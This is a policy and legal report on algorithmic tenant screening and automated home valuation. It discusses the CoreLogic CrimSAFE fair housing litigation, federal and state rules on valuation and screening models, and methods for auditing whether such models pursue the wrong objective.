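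### An objective without a model

To set up CrimSAFE, a landlord fills in a table. The rows are 36 categories of offense, and the four columns separate felonies from lesser offenses and convictions from charges. In each of the 144 cells the landlord enters a number of years, called the lookback period. The rule is then:

flag a record if its age ≤ the lookback period for its category and column

The 144 numbers define which applicants count as a risk, even though nobody fits a model to data here. The definition is crude, because a seven-year lookback counts a six-year-old conviction in full and excludes an eight-year-old one.

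In its appeal brief, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (2024) explained that WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE to flag pending theft cases from the previous three years. Mikhail's charge was about two years old, so a one-year lookback would not have flagged it. Better data would not have changed the result, because CrimSAFE had matched the right record to the right person and the charge was pending.

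CoreLogic advertised CrimSAFE as a way to maintain "a safer community", but refusing a man who could not walk made no one safer. The table did not account for his inability to walk. WinnResidential's policy of making exceptions for disabled applicants could have corrected for this, but its staff did not apply it. The landlord's settings and procedures, rather than a prediction, caused this specification failure.

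Three weeks after the refusal, WinnResidential changed its settings to ignore most pending charges, including theft, because of new guidance from the housing department, HUD. It admitted at trial that it could have screened Mikhail again and approved him in May 2016, but it did not. Correcting an objective helps only future applicants unless the user also rescreens the people it has already rejected.

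CoreLogic also helped set the objective. Its data team alone decided which categories the table contained and which crimes went into each, according to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023). The categories largely followed an FBI system, which exists to compile crime statistics rather than to judge tenants. According to an earlier ruling in the case, cited in the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (November 2023), CoreLogic put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, while conceding that they had no bearing on whether someone would be a suitable tenant. A landlord who wanted to keep out vandals therefore had to flag those drivers as well.

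A CoreLogic training slide warned that "Failure to configure will result in high declines", so a landlord who left a category blank could end up with a stricter filter than one who deliberately chose a setting.

The trial judge found that CoreLogic had no significant input into the numbers that landlords entered. When customers asked for advice, its managers described what other landlords had chosen and said the decision was the customer's. But in notes for a 2019 meeting, CoreLogic suggested that WinnResidential "possibly increase" its settings if it was having trouble with crime. This was close to a recommendation, though it came too late to affect Mikhail.

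### Who knew what

By default, every CrimSAFE user can see the full criminal record. WinnResidential had switched this off for on-site staff because executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions. The report included an instruction for the leasing agent to verify that the records applied to the applicant, but she could see only that there was a criminal court case in Pennsylvania.

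WinnResidential told the state agency that it did not "know the facts behind the criminal background findings" and trusted its vendor's results. The judge noted that its senior managers could open the full record. The regional manager who signed the statement could not, and he seems to have believed that nobody at the company could. According to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, no one at WinnResidential opened Mikhail's full record to reconsider his application. Even that record would not have shown which CrimSAFE category the charge fell into, so a manager who disagreed with the result would have had to work out which setting had caused it.

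CoreLogic had the record and the settings, but it generally did not find out whether a landlord had accepted an applicant. So it could not easily check how landlords used its results, let alone whether the applicants they rejected would have been bad tenants.

### Did CoreLogic make the apartment unavailable?

The Arroyos and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that had helped them, sued CoreLogic in 2018. Their main claim was disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants. The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. The parties disputed whether this prohibition can apply to a company that only reports on applicants.

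The plaintiffs argued that an adverse report makes a home harder to get even if the landlord can overrule it. Landlords paid more for CrimSAFE than for CrimCHECK, a CoreLogic product that passes on every matching record, so they presumably meant to rely on CrimSAFE's filter. In August 2015 CoreLogic advertised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". It later replaced "decline" with "Record(s) Found", which a trial witness called "a soft way of saying 'you're declined.'"

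CoreLogic replied that the filter mostly helps applicants, because it hides records that landlords consider irrelevant. In 2018 the filter let through only 1,568 of the 27,688 records available for WinnResidential's applicants, or less than 6%. It was therefore much milder than rejecting everyone with a record, but the figures don't show that those 1,568 records were good reasons to refuse anyone. CoreLogic also blamed WinnResidential's mistakes. Eleven days before Mikhail's screening, CoreLogic had emailed HUD's new guidance to 262 people at WinnResidential and urged them to have lawyers review their criteria.

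The US Department of Justice compared screening companies to home insurers. Courts had held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing a policy, because lenders require insurance, even though a lender could waive the requirement. The department wanted the trial judge to examine CrimSAFE's specific features and how often landlords departed from its results. The insurer comparison fits a score designed by the vendor better than it fits CrimSAFE, because an insurer applies its own criteria and CrimSAFE applied WinnResidential's.

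The trial judge ruled for CoreLogic in July 2023. She found that the landlord decided who saw the records, which ones mattered, how to review them and whom to accept, and she concluded that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic.

She therefore never assessed the plaintiffs' evidence that CrimSAFE caused racial disparities in every Connecticut rental market, or their proposed alternative, which was essentially a different configuration of CrimSAFE. Under it, CoreLogic would stop flagging charges without a conviction and convictions more than nine years old, and would send the underlying record with every adverse result. An expert witness had testified that people who go five to nine years without an arrest are about as unlikely to offend as people with no record. The Minnesota study of tenancies similarly found no detectable extra risk from felonies more than five years old.

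### The appeals court's decision

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided the case on February 20, 2026. It first considered whether the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had standing, the right to sue. In 1982 the Supreme Court had allowed a suit by a housing group whose counseling service suffered because a landlord gave it false information. Lower courts came to accept any group that had spent money fighting a practice. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, holding that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". The Second Circuit held that the center's spending on investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and revising its training was not enough to give it standing. The center had tried to withdraw its claims five months after the hearing, but the court refused and ruled on them.

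This removed the claim about Black applicants. The Arroyos are Latino, so the center had brought that claim. Fair housing groups can still help rejected applicants sue, and can sue in their own name if a practice directly damages a service they provide. But a rejected applicant needs to know what happened in order to sue, and it took Carmen Arroyo eight months to find out what CrimSAFE had flagged.

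The court then corrected the trial judge on the law. It said the Fair Housing Act "does not exclude any class of defendants", because its wording concerns the results of an action rather than who took it. Courts have applied it to banks, towns, real estate agents and insurers. The judge should have used the first step of the usual disparate impact test to decide whether CoreLogic caused the refusal. Her mistake did not change the outcome, because she had already made the findings needed to decide that question.

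A defendant is liable only if its conduct was the "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning the two are directly linked. Under a 2017 Supreme Court decision, the harm generally has to occur at the first step after the defendant's conduct, and foreseeability alone is not enough. The Second Circuit considered CoreLogic too many steps removed from the harm because, after CoreLogic supplied the software, WinnResidential chose the settings, restricted access to the records and refused the application.

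The plaintiffs objected that CoreLogic could have prevented discrimination by offering narrower settings. The judges answered that federal law allows companies to report convictions, as well as charges less than seven years old, and that making lawful information available does not itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

The plaintiffs also relied on an employment case in which supervisors' biased complaints led an executive to fire someone. The employer could be liable even though the executive was not biased. The judges replied that this reasoning applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else, but WinnResidential was applying its own policies, which "did not originate with CoreLogic".

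Carmen also asked for Mikhail's file, but CoreLogic demanded a power of attorney, which her son no longer had the legal capacity to sign. It later agreed to accept proof that a court had put her in charge of his affairs, but the copies she sent lacked the visible seal needed to make them valid. The trial judge awarded $4,000 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for the months when CoreLogic was asking for the power of attorney. The appeals court reversed the award because Carmen had not sent a valid copy even after clear instructions. It did accept that a delay could injure someone in Mikhail's position, since seeing the file earlier would have let his mother get the charge dropped sooner.

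The family's disability discrimination claims also failed. CoreLogic had never received another request of this kind, so there was no evidence that its procedures had affected disabled people generally.

### Would a vendor's own score be different?

Six days after the Connecticut trial ruling, a Massachusetts judge let the SafeRent Score case go ahead against the same company under its new name. The products divide control differently:

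| | CrimSAFE, as found at trial | SafeRent Score, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which records count? | The landlord, within the vendor's categories | The vendor |
| Who decides how much they count? | The landlord, through the lookback periods | The vendor, through secret weights |
| Can the landlord see the details? | Yes, unless it restricts access | Not the credit details behind the score |
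| Who makes the final decision? | The landlord | The landlord, though some treated the score as final |

The Connecticut judge had also heard ten days of evidence, while the SafeRent case settled before trial.

It is unclear whether the 2026 ruling would protect the vendor of a score. It would if a landlord's final decision is enough to break the link between the vendor and a rejection, because landlords choose the minimum score and can make exceptions, but it might not if the crucial fact was that the landlord had chosen the criteria. The law firm Orrick, in *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling* (2026), attributes the outcome to the landlord's decisions on both the settings and the application, which leaves open what happens when the landlord controls only one.

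The narrower reading fits the opinion better. The judges cited with approval the insurance cases, in which a lender also stood between the insurer and the lost home. Their reply about the "mere conduit" suggests that a landlord who automatically follows a vendor's formula could be one.

CrimSAFE's categories raise a similar question. Mikhail's theft charge matched a setting for theft, so the way CoreLogic grouped offenses did not hurt him. But someone else could be turned away over a traffic accident that CoreLogic had grouped with vandalism, even though the landlord never chose to screen for traffic accidents.

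Other courts could also reach a different result on similar facts. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. The appeals court treated causation as a factual finding, which it would overturn only for clear error. If plaintiffs in another case proved that landlords almost never overrule a product's results, a trial judge could find that the vendor caused the refusals.

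The decision does not protect landlords. The judges did not rule on whether WinnResidential's settings had an unlawful disparate impact, and their reasoning makes the landlord the obvious defendant in future cases.

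## What do current US rules require of valuation and screening models?

Since October 2025, US mortgage lenders have had to keep quality controls on the automated valuation models (AVMs) they use for lending decisions. Each lender chooses its own tests and pass marks, and the rule does not require it to check that the model estimates the right quantity. Bank regulators' 2026 guidance addresses a model's purpose, but banks do not have to follow it. For tenant screening, federal law requires reasonable care over the accuracy of records, but it does not require evidence that a score predicts how tenancies turn out. Federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact, while some states still enforce it and New Jersey has expanded its rules.

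### Which valuations the AVM rule covers

Congress ordered the AVM rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Six federal agencies proposed it in June 2023, received about 50 comments, and published the final version in August 2024. It binds mortgage originators, which are mainly lenders, and the secondary market issuers that turn mortgages into securities. It does not bind the companies that build AVMs. Some commenters wanted it to, because lenders cannot control how vendors make their models. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that the law applies to originators and issuers, and that lenders remain responsible for models they buy.

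Coverage depends on what the lender or issuer does with the AVM:

| Use | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to make a mortgage, and on what terms | Yes |
| Deciding whether to change an existing mortgage | Yes |
| Raising, cutting or suspending a home equity credit line | Yes |
| Deciding whether a loan can go ahead without an appraisal | Yes, if Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or another issuer makes the decision |
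| Preparing an "evaluation", a simpler valuation that banks can use for some loans | Yes |
| Monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans | No |
| Checking a valuation that someone has already completed | No |
| Helping a licensed appraiser prepare an appraisal | No |

The rule applies only to mortgages on a consumer's main home, so it does not cover property tax assessments, free website estimates or the offers Zillow made to buy homes.

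Some commenters wanted the rule to cover AVMs that lenders use to check appraisals, partly so that lenders would catch discriminatory appraisals. The agencies answered that the appraisal, not the check, determines the home's value. But an AVM that wrongly confirms an inflated appraisal can lead to the same oversized loan as one that produces the inflated value itself.

The agencies made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responsible for the models they use to decide on appraisal waivers. A lender sends one of the companies the contract price, or an estimated value if the owner is refinancing. The company's models, which may include an AVM, test whether that figure is acceptable. If it is, and the loan meets other conditions, the lender can skip the appraisal. The agencies assigned responsibility this way because commenters said lenders could not check the models, since the two companies keep their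 data and testing private.

### Five controls and no numbers

Lenders and issuers must adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems designed to:

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the AVM's estimates
2. guard against anyone tampering with the data
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest
4. test and review randomly chosen samples of valuations
5. comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws.

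The first four requirements come from the 2010 law, and the agencies added the fifth under authority that law gave them. None of the five sets a maximum error, a sample size or a testing schedule. Assessors, by contrast, have numeric ranges for their ratio studies.

The agencies reasoned that lenders differ in size and risk, that valuation technology is changing quickly, and that detailed requirements would raise costs and soon become outdated. Most commenters agreed. A minority argued that small banks may prefer clear instructions, and that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large. Some asked for minimum testing standards or standardized confidence scores. The mortgage industry's Common Confidence Score now meets part of that request, but the rule doesn't require lenders to use it.

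The case against a single error limit is strong. A limit suited to a suburb of similar houses might rule out AVMs in a rural county, and one suited to the rural county would be too lax for the suburb. But this objection doesn't apply if the agencies instead require lenders to record which decision each estimate is used for, or to report errors separately for different neighborhoods, because neither requirement needs a national threshold.

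The fifth control drew the most disagreement. Supporters argued that AVMs can reproduce past discrimination through their training data. One commenter said that lenders should test for disparate impact even when a model leaves out race. Opponents replied that the control duplicated existing law and that documented cases of AVM bias were rare. They also warned that small lenders lack the data, staff and bargaining power to examine a vendor's model, and might return to slower, more expensive appraisals. The agencies kept the control because a biased AVM could cause harm in a very large number of valuations.

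Small lenders may have too few sales to test reliably for racial gaps in valuation errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a racial gap in large overvaluations as big as the one Veros's Chicago figures imply (5.7% against 8.5% of sales), a lender would need roughly 1,300 sales in each group. A community bank may take years to make that many loans. An independent tester could pool data from many lenders. The agencies said such testers could be useful but did not require lenders to hire one.

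Borrowers can't easily check compliance either. Another regulation generally entitles applicants for a first-lien mortgage to a copy of any written valuation prepared for their application, including one from an AVM, but not to the method behind it. One commenter feared that borrowers would sue lenders over the AVM rule because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was placing its version among the regulations for the Truth in Lending Act, which allows private lawsuits. The CFPB responded that its authority for the rule came from a different law. The six agencies enforce the rule, along with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

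### Could a lender comply while using the wrong target?

A valuation model with a misspecified objective could probably satisfy the quality controls. The first control requires confidence in the estimates, and the fourth requires tests, but neither requires the lender to show that the estimated quantity suits the decision.

Suppose an owner opens a home equity line soon after buying a home, and the bank relies on the appraisal from the purchase. The home was worth $300,000, but the appraiser knew the contract price and valued the home at $312,600, or 4.2% too high. A year later, prices have not moved, and the bank's AVM correctly values the home at $300,000. The bank treats the difference as a 4% fall in the home's value and cuts the credit line.

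The bank needed to know how much the home's value had changed, but it compared two valuations made in different ways. This AVM would pass random tests against sale prices, and making it more accurate would not fix the problem.

An appraisal waiver can have a similar flaw. If a model accepted any contract price up to 10% above its estimate, a buyer who overpaid by 8% would get the waiver even if the estimate was perfect. The buyer might take the waiver as a sign that the home was worth the price, when the model had tested only whether the price was tolerable.

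Regulators could still act against a lender in either position for unsafe lending, and the fifth control would apply if the error amounted to unlawful discrimination. But if the error affected everyone equally and cost the lender little, the rule would give the lender no clear reason to look for it.

### What the 2026 model guidance adds

When the agencies declined to set detailed standards for AVMs, they pointed to existing guidance, including SR 11-7, a 2011 document on model risk. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

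The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) deals with purpose more directly than the AVM rule. It recommends that development begin with "a clear statement of purpose" and warns that even a sound, accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. Banks that extend a model to a new use should consider further analysis of that use.

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened, in light of the model's objectives and business use. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as markets and customers change. In the home equity example, the bank would detect the problem by comparing the declines it acted on with actual changes in local prices, but not by comparing AVM values with sale prices.

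The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It applies the same principles to purchased models. A vendor may withhold its code or data, but the bank should still understand the model's design and check that the model remains suitable for its intended use.

However, regulators will not criticize a bank just for disregarding SR 26-2. They can act only if the bank manages model risk so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if their models or activities are unusually risky. When small lenders worried in 2024 about how to comply with the AVM rule, the agencies pointed to SR 11-7, but SR 26-2 has since replaced it and generally excludes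 small banks.

SR 26-2 also defines model risk by its "adverse financial consequences". A mistaken cut to a credit line may hurt the homeowner without costing the bank much, so a bank could reasonably rank that risk as low.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to set suitable controls. SR 26-2 would cover an AVM built from decision trees, like Cook County's, if a bank used it. It would not cover a language model that a lender asked to value a home from its listing and photographs, but the AVM rule would, because that rule covers any computerized model a lender uses to value a home.

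### The shrinking federal law behind the fifth control

The fifth control requires compliance with applicable nondiscrimination laws, so what it requires can change even if the AVM rule doesn't. In 2024 the agencies named the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. At the time, federal regulations under both laws recognized disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination.

Effective July 21, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It concluded that the act forbids intentional discrimination but does not authorize disparate impact claims. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026), the rule stops for-profit lenders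 from using race, color, national origin or sex as eligibility criteria in special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organizations sued in May, arguing that the act itself permits disparate impact claims, so the CFPB had no power to remove them. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second, similar lawsuit on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes a legal organization representing them as warning that discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced financial products. A test limited to intent would be poorly suited to finding such discrimination, because a developer can choose a harmful target without intending harm.

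The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. The last briefs are due on January 12, 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before then. The blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court, and says the conservative majority may agree with the CFPB because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

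The change has a limited effect on mortgages because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home lending and appraisals. If an AVM unintentionally undervalued homes in Black neighborhoods, borrowers could bring a claim under that act. A lender that tested only for intentional discrimination would therefore take a legal risk.

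HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. It cited a 2025 presidential order to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision that courts need not defer to agencies' readings of the law. It argued that judges should settle questions of disparate impact liability, and that its regulations do not reflect the latest case law. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026, so the regulations would still be in place.

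HUD's reasons for removing the regulations are not entirely consistent. It says they presume discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, but acknowledges in its own summary of them that a practice with a sufficient justification can be lawful. It also says that removing them would not change anyone's rights or obligations. If so, the direct savings for lenders and landlords would be small. The larger effect may be on enforcement, since HUD is unlikely to bring many cases based on a theory it has rejected.

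The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) went further and repealed its fair lending rule, effective March 9, 2026. The 2024 rule had made the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responsible for considering fair lending compliance and had required both companies to publish three-year plans for reaching underserved communities. In the Federal Register (2026), FHFA said the rule was legally unnecessary, duplicated other agencies' work and was potentially inconsistent with administration policy.

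Most of the 26 comments opposed the repeal. Opponents said the plans could help communities that FHFA's statutory programs do not reach. FHFA conceded that the plans might reach further but preferred programs with a firmer basis in statute. It also stressed that fair lending laws still apply and that it would continue its examinations. The repeal did not change the AVM rule, which is in a separate part of FHFA's regulations.

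FHFA named HUD and the CFPB as the main enforcers of the fair housing and credit laws, but both had already proposed to drop disparate impact from their regulations. This makes FHFA's argument about duplication less convincing, because there would soon be little federal disparate-impact enforcement left to duplicate.

### What federal law requires of tenant screening

No federal rule requires screening companies to show that their scores predict how tenancies turn out. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 sets their main obligations. They must follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible. They must generally leave out arrests, eviction cases and most other negative records after seven years, but they can report convictions indefinitely. They must also show people their own files on request and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days.

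A landlord who rejects an applicant or demands a larger deposit because of a report must notify the applicant. The notice must name the company that supplied the report and state that the company did not make the decision. It must also explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it.

These duties help with false records, but not with a misleading score calculated from accurate ones. If a voucher holder were rejected, the notice would identify who supplied the score but would not disclose that the calculation left out her voucher.

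In 2024 HUD issued guidance on tenant screening that addressed the problem more directly. It urged landlords to consider only information relevant to a tenancy and to let applicants correct or explain their records. It also warned that both landlords and screening companies could be liable for disparate impact. But guidance does not bind courts, and HUD is unlikely to act on that warning while it is trying to remove disparate impact from its regulations.

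### Where states go further

Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, affirming that civil rights protections in housing and lending remain enforceable. Ordinary discrimination laws can still apply to scores even if they were not written with scores in mind. For example, Massachusetts's ban on discrimination against voucher holders supported one of the claims against SafeRent.

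New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025, covering housing and home lending among other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on September 3, 2026. According to the lawsuit, as described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), state officials have said that the rule covers credit history, criminal history and minimum income requirements, and that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The group also says that members that own rental housing would have to review how they screen tenants.

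The association objects that challengers can rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and don't have to show that a disparity is large or statistically meaningful. It also says the rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Under the usual federal test, the challenger has to identify one. The association argues that lenders' safest response would be to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled by early September.

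The objection to national figures has some merit, because a lender's applicants can differ from the general population. SafeRent made the same point about voucher holders. But it makes sense to have the company look for alternatives, because it knows what its model predicts and the applicant usually doesn't. A company defending a score based on card debt might have to show that a score based on rent payments would not work as well. Switching to rent payments as the target would not require the company to treat any applicant differently because of race. The association's concern about race-conscious decisions is stronger when no better target exists and the company can narrow a gap only by adjusting the results for particular groups.

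Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions, including decisions about housing and lending. As passed, it would require many organizations that use such systems to write impact assessments stating each system's purpose, intended uses and performance measures. A reviewer could then compare the stated purpose with the target the model predicts. Legislators later postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026, while they considered revising it, so the final requirements may differ from the 2024 text.

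From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require certain businesses to give notice and explanations when automated technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment in housing or lending decisions. People will be able to opt out in some cases. The regulations may have a limited effect on tenant screening, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the activity that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates.

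An older part of California law directly addresses the voucher problem. When an applicant has a government rent subsidy, the landlord must base any income requirement on the tenant's share of the rent. If the rent is $1,500, the tenant's share is $400 and the landlord requires an income of three times the rent, the applicant needs $1,200 a month instead of $4,500. Since January 2024, a landlord who considers such an applicant's credit history must also let the applicant offer other evidence that they can pay their share, such as pay records or bank statements.

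## Which tests can detect that a model has the wrong objective?

An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect a wrong objective, because it scores the model against the target that is in doubt. An auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as a landlord's rent ledger or a valuation made before a home had an asking price. Seven such tests are practical for home valuations and tenant scores. Each catches only some failures, so an auditor usually has to combine several.

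### Why accuracy tests miss it

Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training. This exposes a model that has memorized its training data. But the held-back cases have the same target as the training data, so the test can't detect a badly chosen target.

Suppose a developer trains a tenant screening model to predict missed credit card payments and tests it on 100 people. Twenty of them miss a payment, and the model flags exactly those 20, so its accuracy is 100%. But 14 of those 20 pay their rent, and four of the other 80 do not. A landlord who rejects everyone the model flags would turn away 14 people who pay their rent and accept four of the ten who don't. The developer can't detect this problem with a larger or newer test set unless it includes rent payments.

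### Comparing the goal, the target and the decision

The easiest test requires only documents and no calculations. The auditor writes down the stated goal, the model's target and the decision the user makes, then asks whether perfect predictions of the target would lead to the right decision. In the home equity example, this test reveals that the bank's decision depended on the change in the home's value, while the target of its automated valuation model (AVM) was the current price.

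This comparison can raise suspicions about all five forms of specification failure. It also works for rule-based filters, which make no predictions that could be scored. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models would not prompt a bank to review such a filter, because the guidance excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it.

Lenders already audit their models, but they start from the inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Reviewers typically check whether each input stands in for race or another protected trait and whether it has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. Lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. This kind of review doesn't check whether the model has the right target, and it covers only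 the inputs the model already has. Every input to a tenant score could be on the green list even if the score left out the applicant's housing voucher.

A written comparison cannot measure how much harm a mismatch does, and it depends on good records. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona. Its staff turned employers' requests into search keywords without recording how they chose the keywords, and its software vendor kept the matching method secret. Auditors of proprietary tenant scores face the same difficulty.

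### Checking against an independent outcome

An independent outcome is one that the model did not learn from and that is closer than the target to the user's goal. For a tenant score, it could be the rent that landlords actually lost. The auditor sorts tenants by score and checks whether landlords lost more rent on those with lower scores.

For a lender's AVM, a later sale can serve the same purpose. Suppose a buyer pays $330,000 for a home and the AVM agrees with that price. Two years later the home sells for $309,000, although local prices have risen 3%. Dividing $309,000 by 1.03 gives an estimated original value of $300,000, so the buyer and the AVM were probably both 10% too high. A test against the first sale price would have shown no error. One resale proves little, since the home may have deteriorated or the seller may have been in a hurry, but a consistent pattern across hundreds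 of resales would be strong evidence that the AVM overvalues homes.

The most direct test for a wrong objective is to compare the model's outputs with later outcomes, using resale prices for home valuations and rent ledgers for tenant screening scores. The test's main weakness is missing data, because few homes resell within two years and rent ledgers cover only the applicants whom landlords accepted (the selective labels problem).

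The new outcome can also share the old target's flaw. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) argues that a model trained on sale prices estimates the typical winning bid, which is higher than most buyers' estimates of a home's value because the highest bidder wins. A later sale price is also a winning bid, so comparing the model's estimate with it would not reveal this gap. The gap hardly matters to a lender, which would also sell a foreclosed home to the highest bidder. It matters more to a buyer who wants to avoid winning by overestimating the home's value the most.

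### Comparing errors across groups and price levels

An auditor can also compare a model's errors across price levels, neighborhoods or demographic groups, which requires knowing the outcome and group for each case. Assessors' COD, PRD and PRB statistics are tests of this kind. The comparison works well for detecting a loss function that penalizes errors on cheap homes too little, but it misses errors that affect all groups equally.

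Sorting homes by their own sale prices can make fair assessments look regressive. *Fairness Drift* (2026) avoids this by ranking neighborhoods by their median sale price in 2016 and 2017, before any of the reassessments it examines. An unusual sale price in 2021 therefore cannot change a home's group.

Once a gap appears, the auditor can look for its cause by changing one part of the model at a time. In one exercise, *Fairness Drift* varies only the learning method and keeps the data, features and test sales the same, so any difference in error must come from the method. The same design would work for a loss function, but outsiders can only approximate it. The researchers rebuilt the assessor's models from public code and archived data because they could not obtain the fitted production model.

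Comparing broad groups can miss gaps within narrower ones. In the Barcelona audit, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but for jobs with mid-level salaries, women made the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. An auditor who tests many subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one comparison in 20 to show a gap by chance, even if no real gaps exist.

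Galdón-Clavell also found no candidates aged 55 or over in the data, although people in that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Comparing candidates with each other could not have revealed their absence. Similarly, a landlord who advertises a minimum credit score may discourage some people from applying, and they then never appear in the landlord's records. An auditor should therefore also compare the applicants with the local population of renters.

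### When fairness measures conflict

There are several ways to compare a score's errors across groups, and they can give opposite answers when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. In this example, a tenant score flags applicants as likely to default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
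| Flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged and would default | 60 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good tenants flagged | 6.7% (60 of 900) | 15% (120 of 800) |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the score flags the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a good tenant in group B is more than twice as likely to be turned away. The developer could flag fewer people in group B, but then the score would miss more of that group's defaulters, or its flags would be more reliable in one group than in the other. If default rates differ between groups, no useful score can equalize all three percentages unless its flags are always correct.

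So a score can fail one of these measures without having a wrong objective. The base rates depend on the target. If "default" in the table means falling behind on a credit card, the two groups might miss rent equally often, and the conflict could disappear if the score predicted missed rent instead. An auditor should therefore check the target before choosing a fairness measure.

### Valuing homes before they are listed

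Most AVM tests compare estimates with recent sale prices. AVM vendors can usually see the asking price, so a model can look very accurate by more or less repeating it. Consider two invented AVMs:

| | Typical error on listed homes | Typical error on unlisted homes |
|---|---|---|
| AVM that leans on the asking price | 2% | 12% |
| AVM that does not | 6% | 7% |

A test on recent sales would rank a model that repeats the asking price above one that estimates a home's value without it. But a lender would do better with the second model when an owner wants to refinance, because the home has no asking price. Even when a home is for sale, the lender already knows the contract price and would learn very little from the first model about whether the buyer is paying too much.

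Vendors have a financial reason to manipulate test results. Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* warns that a vendor can improve its results by submitting a value close to the benchmark, and that testers cannot always tell. Hiding the sale price, as the testing company AVMetrics did in its 48-hour tests, does not help if vendors can still see the asking price.

The solution is to collect the estimates before a home goes on the market. Wierks, in *AVMs Take Center Stage as New Rules Spotlight Performance* (2024), describes a new AVMetrics procedure:

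1. Every month, vendors value every home in the country, more than 100 million in all.
2. They send the values to AVMetrics, which stores them.
3. When a home is later listed or sold, AVMetrics compares the stored values with the new price.

A vendor that values a home before the asking price is set cannot copy that price. In 2023, AVMetrics told federal regulators that most vendors considered a method that stops models from anchoring to the listing price to be fairer and more accurate.

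Wierks, an executive at the AVM vendor First American, also reports on a 2024 test by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). AEI compared five AVMs' valuations of the same 10,000 homes in 34 counties from 2018 to 2023. It checked whether each model's valuations moved toward the asking or sale price once that price became public. The models differed more on this "springiness" than on any other measure, and some got failing grades. Wierks does not say how much springiness inflated the models' accuracy.

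Figures that Zillow published in July 2025 for the Zestimate give an idea of the size of the problem:

| | Homes on the market | Homes off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, United States | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Estimates within 10% of the sale price | 95.4% | 62.7% |
| Median error, New York area | 2.83% | 7.80% |
| Median error, Pittsburgh area | 2.39% | 11.37% |

The choice of test can reverse a ranking of cities by accuracy. Zestimates look more accurate in Pittsburgh than in New York for homes on the market, but much less accurate for homes off the market. The two measures can also move in opposite directions over time. Firks reports in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* that Zillow's error rates for August 2026 were 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off the market. One had improved slightly while the other had worsened.

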